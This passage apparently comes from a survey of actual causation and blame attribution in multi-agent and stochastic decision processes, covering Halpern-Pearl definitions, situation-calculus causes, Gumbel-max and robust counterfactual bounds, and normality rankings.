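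The defender could also accept that the bodyguard's choice was a cause, because an agent can cause an outcome it has no control over. The main program couldn't keep the box out of cell 3 while the backup was on, but its push still moved the box. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) describes two ways of assigning responsibility to a group of agents, one based on whether the group caused the outcome and the other on whether it had a strategy to prevent it. The bodyguard had no such strategy, but the HP definition was only meant to identify causes. In Fischer's terms, the bodyguard's choice was a path-changing cause, because it determined which drink killed the victim. This reply is only partly convincing, because the main program's push did move the box, whereas the antidote did nothing to the victim.

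The minimality requirement also creates a problem. If the assassin with two chances could also have added an antidote at the second chance, changing the second action alone would have saved the victim. That action is then a but-for cause by itself, and the set containing both actions is no longer minimal. Changing the first action alone still wouldn't have helped, because the assassin would have poisoned the water later. So under the 2022 definition, the only cause of death is that the assassin left without adding an antidote, and the poisoning is not part of any cause.

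The HP definition counts both the poisoning and the failure to undo it as causes, which seems right. Similar cases could easily come up with robots. If the persistent robot could have pulled the box back at step 10, its decision to wait at that step becomes a cause of the box being in cell 3, and its push at step 1 stops being one. So the requirement that rules out the bodyguard's action as a cause can also rule out the poisoner's.

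### How often the definitions disagree

To see whether such cases arise outside stories, Triantafyllou and colleagues used Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes. In their team version, each of four players holds cards numbered 1 to N, and the prizes have the same numbers. In each round, the players see the next prize and all play a card at once. The team with the higher total wins the prize, and nobody wins it in a tie. The team with the most points at the end wins the game.

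Two of the players are the agents. The matcher plays the card equal to the prize whenever possible, and the high-low player plays its highest card for large prizes and its lowest for small ones. Their opponents, which the model treats as part of the environment, choose partly at random, from cards no higher than the prize if they are ahead and from cards no lower than the prize otherwise. A player's information state is its hand, the current prize and whether its team is winning.

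The experiment used 50 trajectories for each hand size from 4 to 8 cards. The agents lost or drew in every trajectory, and the question was which of their actions caused them not to win.

Even in a very simple game, an outcome can have many causes. In one five-card game, the prizes came up in the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and everyone matched every prize, so each round was a tie and the game ended 0–0. Under the 2022 definition, there are 19 pairs of a cause and a witness, with nine different causes among them. The matcher's 5 in the first round is a cause by itself, because the agents would have won by a point if the matcher had played a 1 or a 2. Playing either card gives up the biggest prize but saves the 5 for later, against opponents who play lower cards once they are ahead.

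The definitions differ on the high-low player's 5 in the first round. If that player had opened with a 1, it would have played its 5 in the second round under its policy, and the agents still wouldn't have won. If it had opened with a 1 and still played a 4 in the second round, as it did in the actual game, they would have won by a point. So under the but-for definition, the player's first two cards are a joint cause. Under the HP and 2022 definitions, the first card is a cause by itself, with the second card held at 4 as the contingency. The 2022 definition also allows a contingency in which the second card is a 3, which would have won the game by three points. The draw has 12 causes under the but-for definition and seven under the HP definition.

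The two older definitions often broke the new requirements. With six-card hands, the agents take 12 actions between them:

- Counterfactual Eligibility: in at least half of the games, the HP definition included two or more ineligible actions in its causes. The but-for definition included three or more in most games.
- Actual Cause-Witness Minimality: in most games, four or more of the HP definition's causes failed this requirement, out of a total that was usually at least 13. The but-for definition always meets it, because it has no contingencies.

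Forbidding superfluous actions in the contingency removed many, but not all, of the HP definition's minimality violations. Correcting the violations could also greatly change how much responsibility each agent received.

These counts show that the choice of definition matters in ordinary play. They don't show that the HP definition is wrong, because the argument for the requirements still depends on the two poisoning stories. Ineligible actions are also especially likely in Goofspiel, because playing a different card changes the player's hand in the next round, and the hand is part of the information state. In the 0–0 draw, for example, one cause under the HP definition includes the matcher's cards in both the second and the third round, although changing the second-round card leaves the matcher with 2, 3 and 4 instead of 1, 2 and 3. None of the nine causes under the 2022 definition contains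 two cards from the same player. We should expect fewer violations in a task where actions have less effect on what the agent later sees.

The experiment by Triantafyllou and colleagues also assumed knowledge of every player's policy and of the noise in each game, including the noise behind the opponents' random choices. They found the causes by exhaustive search, limited to sets of at most four actions. That limit keeps the results readable, but the search would miss the persistent robot's first push, which needs a set of ten actions.

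In *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) replaced the exhaustive search with one that spends more time on promising changes. Because of the minimality requirement, once a set of actions is known to change the outcome, the search can skip every larger set that contains it. In the card game Euchre with ten-card hands, the search needed at most 420,000 simulated steps to find each agent's exact share of responsibility. An exhaustive search of a single game could take more than 10 billion steps.

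They also tried the search without knowing the noise. They drew ten samples of noise that fitted the observed game, using the Gumbel-max models explained in the next section, and averaged the results. In many games the answer was still inaccurate, even when the search was long enough to be exact for most of the samples. More computing power can't fix this, because several settings of the noise may fit the same record of a game but imply different causes.

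### Picking the action that made it true

We can avoid most of these problems by finding the action in the log that made the outcome true. Vitaliy Batusov and Mikhail Soutchanski based achievement causation, which they proposed in 2018, on this idea. It uses the situation calculus, a logic in which every change comes from an action and the model specifies when each action is possible and what it does. The primary cause of an outcome is the action that turned it from false to true, provided that no later action in the log made it false again. An earlier action is an indirect cause if it made the primary cause possible or enabled it to have its effect. Actions that did the same for an indirect cause are also indirect causes.

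On this account, the persistent robot's first push is the cause because the box entered cell 3 at that step and stayed there. We don't need to know what the robot would have done later. If the outcome is that the victim has a deadly drink, the account also gives the same answers as the 2022 definition in both poisoning stories. The first poisoning made the water deadly, and the assassin's action made the wine deadly. The bodyguard's choice isn't even an indirect cause, since poisoning the wine was already possible, and would have been deadly, before the bodyguard acted. Even if the first assassin could have added an antidote, the poisoning is still the cause, because nobody undid it.

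But the account covers only outcomes that were false at the start and became true. If a box never left the doorway, its staying there has no achievement cause, so the account can't explain why the robot didn't clear the doorway. The standard version also assumes that actions happen one at a time, which rules out two robots pushing at the same moment.

It needs adjusting if the log records what the agent did but not how the world reacted. Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv (2024), in *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains*, consider a robot that travels through two risky places and then to a safe one. It may become vulnerable to interference on entering either risky place. It is vulnerable at the end of the trip, but the log doesn't show where that happened. They examine every run that fits the log and the outcome. Moving to the first risky place was certainly a cause, because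 either the robot became vulnerable there or the move allowed it to reach the second. Moving to the second was only possibly a cause. The number of runs can grow exponentially with the length of the log, so they also give a method that works backwards one action at a time instead of listing the runs.

Some authors think a theory of causes should compare what happened with an alternative, which achievement causation does not do. Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, define a cause as the shortest opening stretch of the log that meets two conditions. First, the outcome must be true from the end of that stretch onwards. Second, the outcome must not occur if we delete the stretch and any later actions that become impossible without it.

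This brings back the problem of preemption. If a robot picks up object C and then object D, and we ask why it is holding something, Liu and Belle's definition counts both pickups as the cause, although the first was enough. They acknowledge the difficulty and compare it to the joint causes of the HP definition. Their definition also has trouble with the bodyguard example. A cause has to start at the beginning of the log, and the victim's drink is deadly only after the assassin acts, so the cause includes both the bodyguard's antidote and the assassin's poison.

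Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026), in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, extend achievement causation to quantities that change continuously. In their example, the question is why the core of a nuclear power plant reached 1,000 degrees. The core starts at −50 degrees. At second 5 a pipe ruptures, and the core begins to warm by 35 degrees a second. At second 15 the cooling system also fails, and the rate rises to 100 degrees a second. Somebody measures the radiation at second 20, and somebody repairs the pipe at second 26.

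The core reached 1,000 degrees at second 22. The last action before that was the radiation measurement, which had no effect on the temperature. Khan and colleagues instead look for the action that set the rate of warming at second 22. By this test, the failure of the cooling system is the primary cause, and the rupture is only a contributing one.

They then check the result with a modified but-for test. Suppose the repair had come at second 40. Without the cooling failure, the rupture alone would still have brought the core to 1,000 degrees at second 35, so the ordinary but-for test would not count the failure as a cause. In the modified test, they replace the failure with an action that does nothing and find the primary cause in the new log, which is the rupture. When they replace the rupture too, the core stays at −50 degrees. Khan and colleagues prove that repeatedly replacing primary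 causes in this way eventually removes the outcome or makes the log impossible to carry out, unless one of the conditions that drive the change was present from the start.

They don't offer this as proof that their definition is correct, and they point out that a definition that always picked the last action in the log would pass the same test. The test also keeps every other action at its logged time. An operator who saw only a ruptured pipe might have repaired it earlier or later, but in the replay the repair still happens at second 40.

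## Counterfactuals when outcomes are partly random

On the slippery floor, we could easily say what would have happened without the push, because the box never moves unless the robot pushes it. The question is harder when the outcome of the alternative action is also random. Suppose the robot can push the box near the bottom or near the top, and either kind of push moves it half the time. The robot pushed near the bottom and the box didn't move. Would a push near the top have moved it?

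The MDP contains only the two success rates, and at least three SCMs reproduce them:

- With shared noise, both pushes work whenever the wheels grip the floor, which happens half the time. The low push failed, so the wheels weren't gripping and the high push would have failed too. The probability that it would have worked is 0.
- With independent noise, each push uses its own motor, and each motor cuts out half the time regardless of the other. We learn nothing about the second motor from the failure of the first, so the probability is 0.5.
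- With opposed noise, a load inside the box slides to the top or the bottom, and the box moves only if the robot pushes level with the load. The low push failed, so the load was at the top and the high push would have worked. The probability is 1.

If the two pushes were the robot's only options, the low push was a but-for cause of the box staying put under opposed noise, but not under shared noise. More trials wouldn't distinguish the three cases, because each push works about half the time in all of them. To find out which case holds, an engineer would have to make both pushes at the same moment with the same noise, though opening the box might also show it.

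### What the success rates can tell us

Suppose an agent took an action and it failed. Let p be the success rate of that action and q the success rate of the other action. Let x be the probability that, on the same occasion, the other action would work and the one taken would not. The action taken fails with probability 1 − p, so the probability that the other would have worked, given that failure, is x/(1 − p).

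The success rates limit x from both sides. It can't be more than q or more than 1 − p. It also can't be less than q − p, because the other action works with probability q, and at most p of that can come from moments when both would work. So the answer lies between

max(0, (q − p)/(1 − p)) and min(1, q/(1 − p))

With p = q = 0.5, the bounds are 0 and 1, so we learn nothing from the failure about whether a high push would have moved the box. If the high push instead works 80% of the time, the bounds are 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and 1. The probability is 0.6 with shared noise, 0.8 with independent noise and 1 with opposed noise, so a high push would probably have moved the box whichever SCM is right.

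The bounds are narrow when the outcome was the one we expected. If the low push works only 10% of the time and failed, the probability that the high push would have worked is between 0.78 and 0.89. If the low push works 90% of the time and failed, the bounds are 0 and 1. The bounds therefore tend to be wide in the cases people mostly investigate, which are failures of actions that normally work.

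### Choosing one model

Most researchers who want a single answer have picked one SCM and used it throughout. The usual choice comes from Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, who wanted to know whether patients who died would have lived under a different treatment policy. They start with an example in which an action can lead to four states:

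| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Other action | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

To turn the table into an SCM, we can divide a line from 0 to 1 into one stretch per state, each as long as that state's probability under a given action, and draw a random point U to pick the state. Laying out the states in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 2, 4, 3 reproduces the table exactly. The action taken led to state 2, so in either order U fell between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the other action, that stretch belongs to state 3 in the first order and state 4 in the second, so the agent would certainly have ended up in whichever state the chosen order puts there.

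State 3 is a strange answer. The other action makes state 3 less likely than before and leaves state 2 just as likely, so why would the agent have moved from 2 to 3? Oberst and Sontag exclude such answers with a condition they call counterfactual stability. Write pⱼ for the probability of state j under the action taken and p′ⱼ for its probability under the other action. If the run led to state i, the other action could have led to a different state j only if

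p′ⱼ/pⱼ > p′ᵢ/pᵢ

In the example, this ratio is 1 for state 2, 0 for state 1, 0.83 for state 3 and 2.5 for state 4. So the agent would have ended up in state 2 or state 4.

The Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition and gives exact probabilities. It works as follows:

1. For each state j, draw a number uⱼ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ). This is the noise, and its distribution is called the Gumbel distribution.
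2. Give each state the score log pⱼ + gⱼ. The agent moves to the state with the highest score, which turns out to be state j with probability exactly pⱼ.
3. To ask about the other action, keep only those draws of the noise for which the observed state has the highest score.
4. Replace each pⱼ with p′ⱼ, leave the noise alone and see which state now has the highest score.
5. Repeat with many draws and count how often each state comes out on top.

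Changing the action adds log(p′ⱼ/pⱼ) to the score of state j. Another state can overtake the observed one only if the amount added to its score is larger than the amount added to the observed state's score, which is the stability condition.

In the four-state example, the model gives a probability of about 77% for state 2 and 23% for state 4. Stability alone doesn't imply these numbers, because some SCMs that satisfy it make state 2 certain and others make state 4 certain. The 77% comes from the shape of the Gumbel distribution, which economists have used to model how consumers choose between products. Nobody has shown that it also describes how patients respond to treatment or how agents move on slippery floors. Oberst and Sontag say that data alone can't distinguish their mechanism from any other that reproduces the same probabilities.

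With only two outcomes, stability does determine the answer. Oberst and Sontag prove that in this case it implies Pearl's older monotonicity assumption, under which the action with the higher success rate works whenever the other one would. This gives the shared-noise answers for the robot, which are 0 when both pushes work half the time and 0.6 when the high push works 80% of the time.

Epidemiologists have assumed monotonicity to study water sanitation in Kenya, which is plausible because clean water is unlikely to make anyone ill who would have stayed well on dirty water. The assumption is much less plausible for two antibiotics that each cure half of all patients, because it means that both drugs cure exactly the same half. If some infections resist one drug and some resist the other, a Gumbel-max model will wrongly predict that switching drugs would have helped nobody.

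Oberst and Sontag tested the model on simulated sepsis patients. The simulator tracks four vital signs and offers three treatments, and one patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose levels fluctuate. Oberst and Sontag generated 1,000 patient histories under a good policy, hid glucose and diabetes from the data, and trained a new policy on what remained. The reward was 1 for discharge and −1 for death. The original policy averaged 0.31. The learned MDP predicted an average of 0.81 for the new policy, but the new policy actually averaged −0.27.

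The counterfactual estimates were as overoptimistic as the MDP they came from, but they helped identify cases worth examining. In 10% of the histories, the patient had died but, according to the model, would most likely have survived under the new policy. Oberst and Sontag examined one of these patients and found that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. This use of counterfactuals is fairly safe even if the Gumbel-max model is wrong, because a doctor checks each case against the patient's chart. Using the same estimates to decide who was at fault would be much riskier.

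### Replaying a whole run

So far we have changed one action and looked one step ahead. To replay a whole run, we can build a counterfactual MDP, as *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* does with the Gumbel-max model. This is a version of the MDP for one particular run, with different transition probabilities at each step. If the agent takes the recorded action in the recorded state, it moves to the recorded next state with probability 1. For every other state and action, the probabilities are calculated using the noise inferred for that step.

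A physician could use this to ask how a patient's treatment might have gone better with at most k changes. The algorithm works backwards from the last step. For each state and each number of changes still available, it compares keeping the recorded action with switching to the best alternative, which uses up one change. The result is a policy rather than a fixed list of treatments, because the patient could have responded to the first change in several ways.

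Each step of this replay depends on the assumed SCM, so errors can accumulate over a long run. The best policy under one SCM may perform badly under another.

### Bounding over every model

We can look for conclusions that hold under every SCM that reproduces the MDP, instead of choosing one. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, show how to do this without checking the SCMs one by one. They treat each possible value of the noise as a lookup table that gives the next state for every combination of state and action. An SCM then assigns probabilities to the tables so that together they reproduce the MDP. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 10³⁰ tables, far too many to search.

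Lally and colleagues prove that no search is necessary. The bounds for a state and action depend only on the transition probabilities of that pair and of the pair that occurred. If the observed transition had probability o, and a next state has probability q under the alternative, the counterfactual probability of that next state is between max(0, (q − (1 − o))/o) and min(1, q/o). This is the formula we derived for the two pushes, with o in place of 1 − p.

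These bounds are often 0 and 1, and after several steps they may allow almost anything. To narrow them, Lally and colleagues assume stability and add a condition they call counterfactual monotonicity, which differs from Pearl's. It has two parts:

- The state that occurred can't be less likely in the counterfactual than the MDP says.
- A state that could have occurred but didn't can't be more likely in the counterfactual than the MDP says.

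They justify the second part with an example in which the Gumbel-max model gives an odd answer. From state 0, an agent moves to states 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and on this run it moved to state 1. In the counterfactual, it starts in state 1, from which it moves to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. States 0 and 2 were equally likely on the actual run and neither occurred, so we seem to have learned nothing about which of them the agent would have reached. Yet the Gumbel-max model changes the probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65, whereas the new condition keeps them at 0.4 and 0.6.

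For the robot whose high push works 80% of the time, the new condition lowers the upper bound from 1 to 0.8, so the answer is between 0.6 and 0.8. But the condition also excludes opposed noise, which was a plausible explanation for a load sliding around in a box, and the doctor's idea that if one antibiotic has failed, a different kind is more likely than usual to work. Lally and colleagues say that users can drop either assumption where it doesn't apply, and anyone asking about two rival treatments probably should.

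Under the combined assumptions, a small change in a probability can also change the answer abruptly. If both pushes work half the time, stability makes the answer exactly 0. If the high push instead works 51% of the time, the formulas give a range from 0.02 to 0.51. They give a range because Lally and colleagues apply stability only to the transition that occurred. Oberst and Sontag's version also covers the case in which the low push had worked, and gives 0.02.

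To find a policy that would have done well under every remaining SCM, Lally and colleagues put the bounds into the counterfactual MDP and choose actions by their worst-case return. They compared this policy with the best one under the Gumbel-max model, using 100 recorded runs in each of several simulated tasks. One task was to cross a grid while avoiding a dangerous square, in a fairly predictable version and a much more random one. The table gives the average worst-case return of each policy:

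| Task | Worst-case policy | Gumbel-max policy |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, predictable | 346 | 304 |
| Grid, random | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis treatment | 1,660 | −85 |
| Frozen Lake (navigation) | 37 | 3 |
| Aircraft control | −99 | −221 |

The worst-case policy was certain to score higher, since it maximizes the number in the table. The comparison is useful because it measures the gap, which is how much we could lose by trusting the Gumbel-max model if it is wrong. But when the recorded sepsis run had ended in catastrophe, the cautious worst-case policy did worse on average than the Gumbel-max policy, although neither reliably improved on what had happened.

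The bounds were much wider in the random grid. Without any assumptions, the average gap between the lower and upper bound was 0.10 in the predictable grid and 0.65 in the random one, excluding transitions with an upper bound of 0. Both assumptions together, though fairly strong, reduced the gaps only to 0.08 and 0.55.

Lally and colleagues also found that their bounds, averaged over many runs, contained the true return of a new policy, and that the Gumbel-max estimate came close to it. This shows that the calculations are right, but it can't show that the Gumbel-max model is right, because every SCM that fits the MDP gives the correct average over runs.

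### Estimated probabilities and the smallest change

All of this assumes that we know the transition probabilities, but in practice we have to estimate them from a limited number of runs. In a follow-up from October 2026, Lally and colleagues replace each probability with a confidence interval and take the widest bounds that any MDP within the intervals allows.

Suppose we know only that the low push works between 45% and 55% of the time and the high push between 75% and 85%. The answer is lowest when the low push works 55% of the time and the high push 75%, which gives (0.75 − 0.55)/0.45 = 0.44 instead of 0.6. If the intervals contain the true MDP with 90% confidence, the counterfactual bounds are correct with at least 90% confidence, as long as the assumptions about the SCM hold.

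More data narrows the bounds only up to a point. In the predictable grid, a good policy had a true average return of 333. Lally and colleagues calculated average bounds on its counterfactual return, using different numbers of simulated runs to estimate the MDP:

| Runs used to estimate the MDP | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 |
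| Exact probabilities known | 249 | 387 |

With a million runs, the gap is 148, and perfect knowledge of the MDP would reduce it only to 138. The remaining 138 comes from uncertainty about the SCM, which no number of runs can remove.

Lally and colleagues then ask how few actions the agent would have had to change to get a good enough result under every model. They call the answer a minimal robust counterfactual intervention. Given a run with a return below some threshold λ, it is a policy that meets two conditions:

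- It changes at most k of the recorded actions, however the replay turns out, and its expected return is at least λ even in the worst case that the bounds allow.
- No policy that changes fewer actions can guarantee this.

The algorithm is the same as the earlier one for k changes, except that it uses the worst-case return and looks for the smallest k that reaches λ. In one recorded run, an agent in the grid walked into a fire. Changing one action so that it stepped back towards the start would have kept it out of the fire on most replays, but it would never have reached the goal. Changing two actions, including the one that led into the fire, would have got it to the goal on more than 60% of replays. So which actions we blame depends on whether we compare the fire with staying safe or with reaching the goal.

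Under the Gumbel-max model, fewer changes often appeared to be enough, especially in the predictable grid and the aircraft task. Someone who relied on it could blame a single action for a failure that would have happened anyway under another SCM that fits the same data.

Lally and colleagues describe these interventions as a robust counterpart of actual causes. Every action the policy doesn't change stays as recorded, much as the HP definition lets us hold later actions fixed. But the guarantee concerns the expected return, so the changes might still have failed on this occasion. The method also looks for the smallest number of changes, while the HP definition accepts any set of events that contains no smaller cause. If changing either one early action or two later ones would have prevented an accident, the method finds only the early action.

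### Chance with nothing behind it

In a structural causal model (SCM), whether the wheels would slip or grip on that run was already determined, and we just didn't know which. But some random outcomes may not be determined by any hidden factor. If slipping is one of them, there is no fact about what a high push would have done.

*Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Lally, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) uses a kind of model, developed by Beckers, that replaces the deterministic functions of an SCM with probabilities. From a run we learn only that this action in this state led to this result. If the agent had taken the same action, the result would have been the same, but the results of any other action have their ordinary probabilities. A high push would therefore have worked with probability 0.5 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, just as with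 independent noise. Some methods for dividing credit between actions also assume independent noise. Anyone who re-runs a language-model agent from some step with fresh randomness is, in effect, assuming it too.

This avoids the problem of choosing an SCM, but it can discard too much of what actually happened. An MDP treats the whole next state as one variable. If the state includes the weather, then changing the robot's push also means resampling the weather, although the push has no effect on it. To keep the weather fixed, the modeller has to give it its own variable.

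Hidden facts about a patient also shouldn't change between the real and the imagined treatment. Lally and colleagues therefore combine irreducible chance with one hidden factor that stays the same throughout the run. A number Δ limits how much this factor can change the odds of any transition. When Δ = 1, the factor has no effect, and larger values allow a larger effect. To choose Δ, they hide each observed variable in turn, measure how much the odds change, and assume that the hidden factor matters no more than the most important observed variable.

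They tried this on the sepsis simulator, with diabetes as the hidden factor and ten recorded runs for each group of patients. For diabetic patients, the worst-case estimate was an average improvement of 3.4 in the return over the recorded treatment, and the true improvement was 7.4. For the others, the estimate was a loss of 0.5, but the policy improved the return by 5.0. The estimates were cautious, as intended, though results varied so much between runs that the averages are rough.

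### Asking about probabilities instead

We could also ask whether the action made the outcome more likely, instead of asking what would have happened otherwise. If the low push works half the time and the high push works 80% of the time, choosing the low push raised the probability of failure from 0.2 to 0.5. This is true under every SCM that matches the MDP, because it follows from the MDP alone.

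Preemption is again a problem if we only compare probabilities. *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition* (Fenton-Glynn, 2016) describes a mafia boss who orders Sonny, a poor shot, to shoot a police chief. A rival boss has sent Turk, who never misses but will arrive later. If Sonny shoots and misses, guards will take the chief to safety before Turk arrives. Sending Sonny therefore lowers the probability that the chief dies, since Turk would otherwise have been certain to kill him. But if Sonny shoots and kills the chief, the order was plainly a cause of the death.

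Fenton-Glynn solves this by combining probabilities with the contingencies of the HP definition. Turk never fired on the actual run. If we hold that fixed, sending Sonny raises the probability of death from zero to Sonny's chance of hitting.

In *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems*, Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour (2025) turned this idea into an algorithm for controllers with noisy behaviour. In their simplest example, a car tries to drive up a hill, and its first move puts it in one of two states with equal probability. The probability that it enters the slower state and then fails to reach the top is 0.345, while the probability that it fails without entering that state is 0.15. They therefore count being in the slower state as a cause of the failure. The example holds no contingencies fixed, so it only compares these two probabilities.

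The comparison also depends on how often the car visits each state. If it entered the slower state only 10% of the time, the two probabilities would be 0.069 and 0.27, and the slower state would no longer count as a cause, even though failure would still be more than twice as likely after it as after the other state. This is a serious drawback for anyone investigating a crash that began with a rare event.

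Rafieioskouei and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated F-16 autopilot climbing from 1,000 to 1,400 feet. They traced a failure to a state at 1,293 feet from which the aircraft was certain to exceed its G-force limit, because it had climbed so quickly that the autopilot corrected abruptly. Grouping similar states cut the search on their largest F-16 model from 2 hours 40 minutes to under 7 minutes. The simulator was deterministic, and they added noise by drawing the transition probabilities at random, so the experiment is better evidence of the algorithm's speed than of how aircraft behave.

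Whether an action raised the probability of an outcome is a different question from whether the outcome would have happened without it. If a low push and a high push each work half the time, choosing the low one didn't make failure more likely, even if the load was at the top of the box and a high push would certainly have worked. Working out whether a particular patient would have survived still requires a counterfactual, with bounds or assumptions. People can often make better choices next time without one, because the noise will be different then. In *Robot pouring*, Maldonado, Krumme and colleagues (2025) use Fenton-Glynn's definition for this purpose. They train neural networks to estimate the probabilities, identify what caused a robot to spill while pouring, and use the answer to choose settings that make another spill less likely.

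## Choosing what would normally have happened

The but-for test accepts any alternative that would have changed the outcome, however odd, so a robot arm could count as a cause of a cup still standing because it could have knocked the cup over. When people say that an action made a difference, they are usually comparing what happened only with what would normally have happened.

The need for such a comparison is clearest when somebody did nothing. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) discusses a homeowner who goes on holiday in hot, dry weather. The next-door neighbour doesn't water the flowers, and they die. They would have lived if the neighbour had watered them, so the neighbour's failure is a but-for cause of their death. But they would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered them, so her failure is a but-for cause too. Philosophers call this the Queen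 of England problem, and it applies to many other absences. *Causing and Nothingness* (Beebee, 2004) points out that, by the same test, you can read this page partly because no lion is in the room.

### Ranking possible worlds

Halpern and Hitchcock leave the causal model unchanged and add a ranking of possible worlds by how normal they are. A world is a list with one value for each variable in the model. To show that an event was a cause under the HP definition, we need a witness, which is a world where we change the event, perhaps fix some other variables, and the outcome doesn't happen. Halpern and Hitchcock accept a witness only if it is at least as normal as the actual world. They apply this filter to the 2005 version of the definition, but it works with other versions too.

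The filter rules out the Queen as a cause, because a world in which she waters a stranger's flowers is less normal than one in which she doesn't, so it can't be a witness. It rules out the robot arm in the same way if we agree that arms don't normally knock over cups.

The ranking may leave some pairs of worlds unranked. As a rough guide, one world is more normal than another if some of its variables have more typical values and none have less typical ones. If each world is more typical than the other in some respect, neither is at least as normal as the other, and the witness doesn't count.

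This separates the forest fire, with its lightning and dropped match, from the coffee that Assassin decided not to poison, even though the two cases have the same equations. The 2005 version counts the lightning as a cause of the fire and likewise counts Bodyguard's antidote as a cause of Victim's survival. The verdicts differ if lightning, dropped matches, poison and antidotes are all atypical. In the forest, the witness is a world with neither lightning nor a match, which is more normal than what happened, so both remain causes. In the coffee case, the witness has poison and no antidote, while the actual world had an antidote and no poison. These two worlds can't be compared for normality, so neither the antidote nor Assassin's restraint is a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock are content with the verdict on Assassin's restraint.

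The ranking also lets us grade causes. Of two causes, the better one is the one whose most normal witness is more normal. We blame a fire on the match rather than the oxygen because a world without the match is much more normal than a world without oxygen. In a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, we might blame the oxygen.

Early events in a long chain often count as weaker causes than later ones. In one of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, a lit match ignites a cask of rum, the ship burns, the insurer loses a fortune and one of its executives commits suicide. To show that the match was a cause of the death, we need a world that has no lit match but still has the rum, other flammable material nearby, the insurance policy and a mentally unstable executive. If any of these were missing, the match would have made no difference. To show that the insurer's loss was a cause, we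 need only a world without the loss in which the executive is still unstable. An agent's first action in a long trajectory is likewise a weak cause if its effect depended on a series of unusual later events.

Halpern and Hitchcock don't say which ranking is correct. Philosophers disagree about whether failing to do something can be a cause, and the ranking can represent each of their positions on the neighbour:

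| Position | How normal is a world in which the neighbour waters the flowers? | Is the neighbour's failure a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions are never causes | Less normal than what happened | No |
| Omissions are second-rate causes | At least as normal as what happened, but less normal than cool weather | Yes, but the hot weather is a better one |
| Omissions are full causes | As normal as cool weather | Yes, as much as the hot weather |
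| It depends on duty | At least as normal as what happened if the neighbour was supposed to water them | Only if the neighbour had a duty |

A drawback of this flexibility is that the ranking can't settle a disagreement about the neighbour, though two people can use it to identify exactly what they disagree about. On the "full causes" row, the Queen also counts as a cause again.

### What is usual and what is required

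"Normal" can mean that something usually happens or that it is supposed to happen. The two often coincide, since most people do most of what they should. But if the neighbour promised to water the flowers and is known to break promises, watering them was supposed to happen even though it wasn't what would usually happen.

People's judgements about causes respond to both senses of "normal". In an experiment by Knobe and Fraser that Halpern and Hitchcock describe, a receptionist keeps pens on a desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but both usually do. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has no pen to write down an important message. Participants rated their agreement with "Professor Smith caused the problem" at 2.2 on average, on a scale from −3 to 3. Other participants rated the same claim about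 the assistant at −1.2. Both actions were but-for causes and both were usual, so the difference must come from the rule.

When Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7, the gap was smaller, with 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. When they gave professors permission in another version, the professor's score fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, although nothing about the assistant had changed.

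Rules can even outweigh frequency. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) reports a version in which assistants are allowed to take pens but never do, while professors are not allowed to take them but always do. Participants still tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant didn't.

The difference between the two senses matters just as much for a robot. Suppose the robot pushes 90% of the time, and on this run it pushed and the box moved. If normal means usual, a world in which the robot stayed is less normal than what happened, so that world can't be a witness and the push was not a cause of the box moving. An anonymous referee raised this kind of worry with Halpern and Hitchcock, that a typical event whose absence would be atypical could never be a cause. If normal means required, the answer depends on the robot's instructions.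 If they were to leave the box alone, the push can count as a cause of the box moving, however often the robot pushes. If the robot's job is to clear a doorway and it stays, its staying is a cause of the blockage.

A rule can settle the baseline only if we can tell whether the agent broke it without first knowing what the agent caused. Halpern and Hitchcock give "don't cause problems" as an example of a rule that fails this condition. Many instructions people would like to give robots, such as "don't cause damage", also fail it.

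Icard and colleagues think that people combine the two senses into a single impression of how normal an event is, and that this impression guides which alternatives they imagine. Let c be the normality of the candidate cause, as a number from 0 to 1. With probability c, we imagine the event happening and ask whether it would have been enough for the outcome, even if other things had varied as they usually do. Otherwise we imagine it not happening and ask whether the outcome would have failed to occur. The strength of the cause is then

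(1 − c) × necessity + c × sufficiency

When the two robots push a heavy box together, the left robot's push is necessary, so its necessity is 1. It is sufficient only if the right robot also pushes, so its sufficiency is the normality of the right robot's push, say 0.5. If the box is light, the left robot's push has sufficiency 1, but its necessity is 0 because the right robot pushed anyway.

| | Left push is unusual (c = 0.1) | Left push is usual (c = 0.9) |
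|---|---|---|
| Heavy box, which needs both pushes | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Light box, which needs only one | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The first row is the familiar pattern, in which abnormal events seem more like causes. In the second row, either event would have been enough, and abnormal events are predicted to seem less like causes. Icard and colleagues knew of no earlier studies that had looked for this effect, and their two experiments found it for both kinds of norm. So whether people pick out the unusual event as the cause depends on how the events combine.

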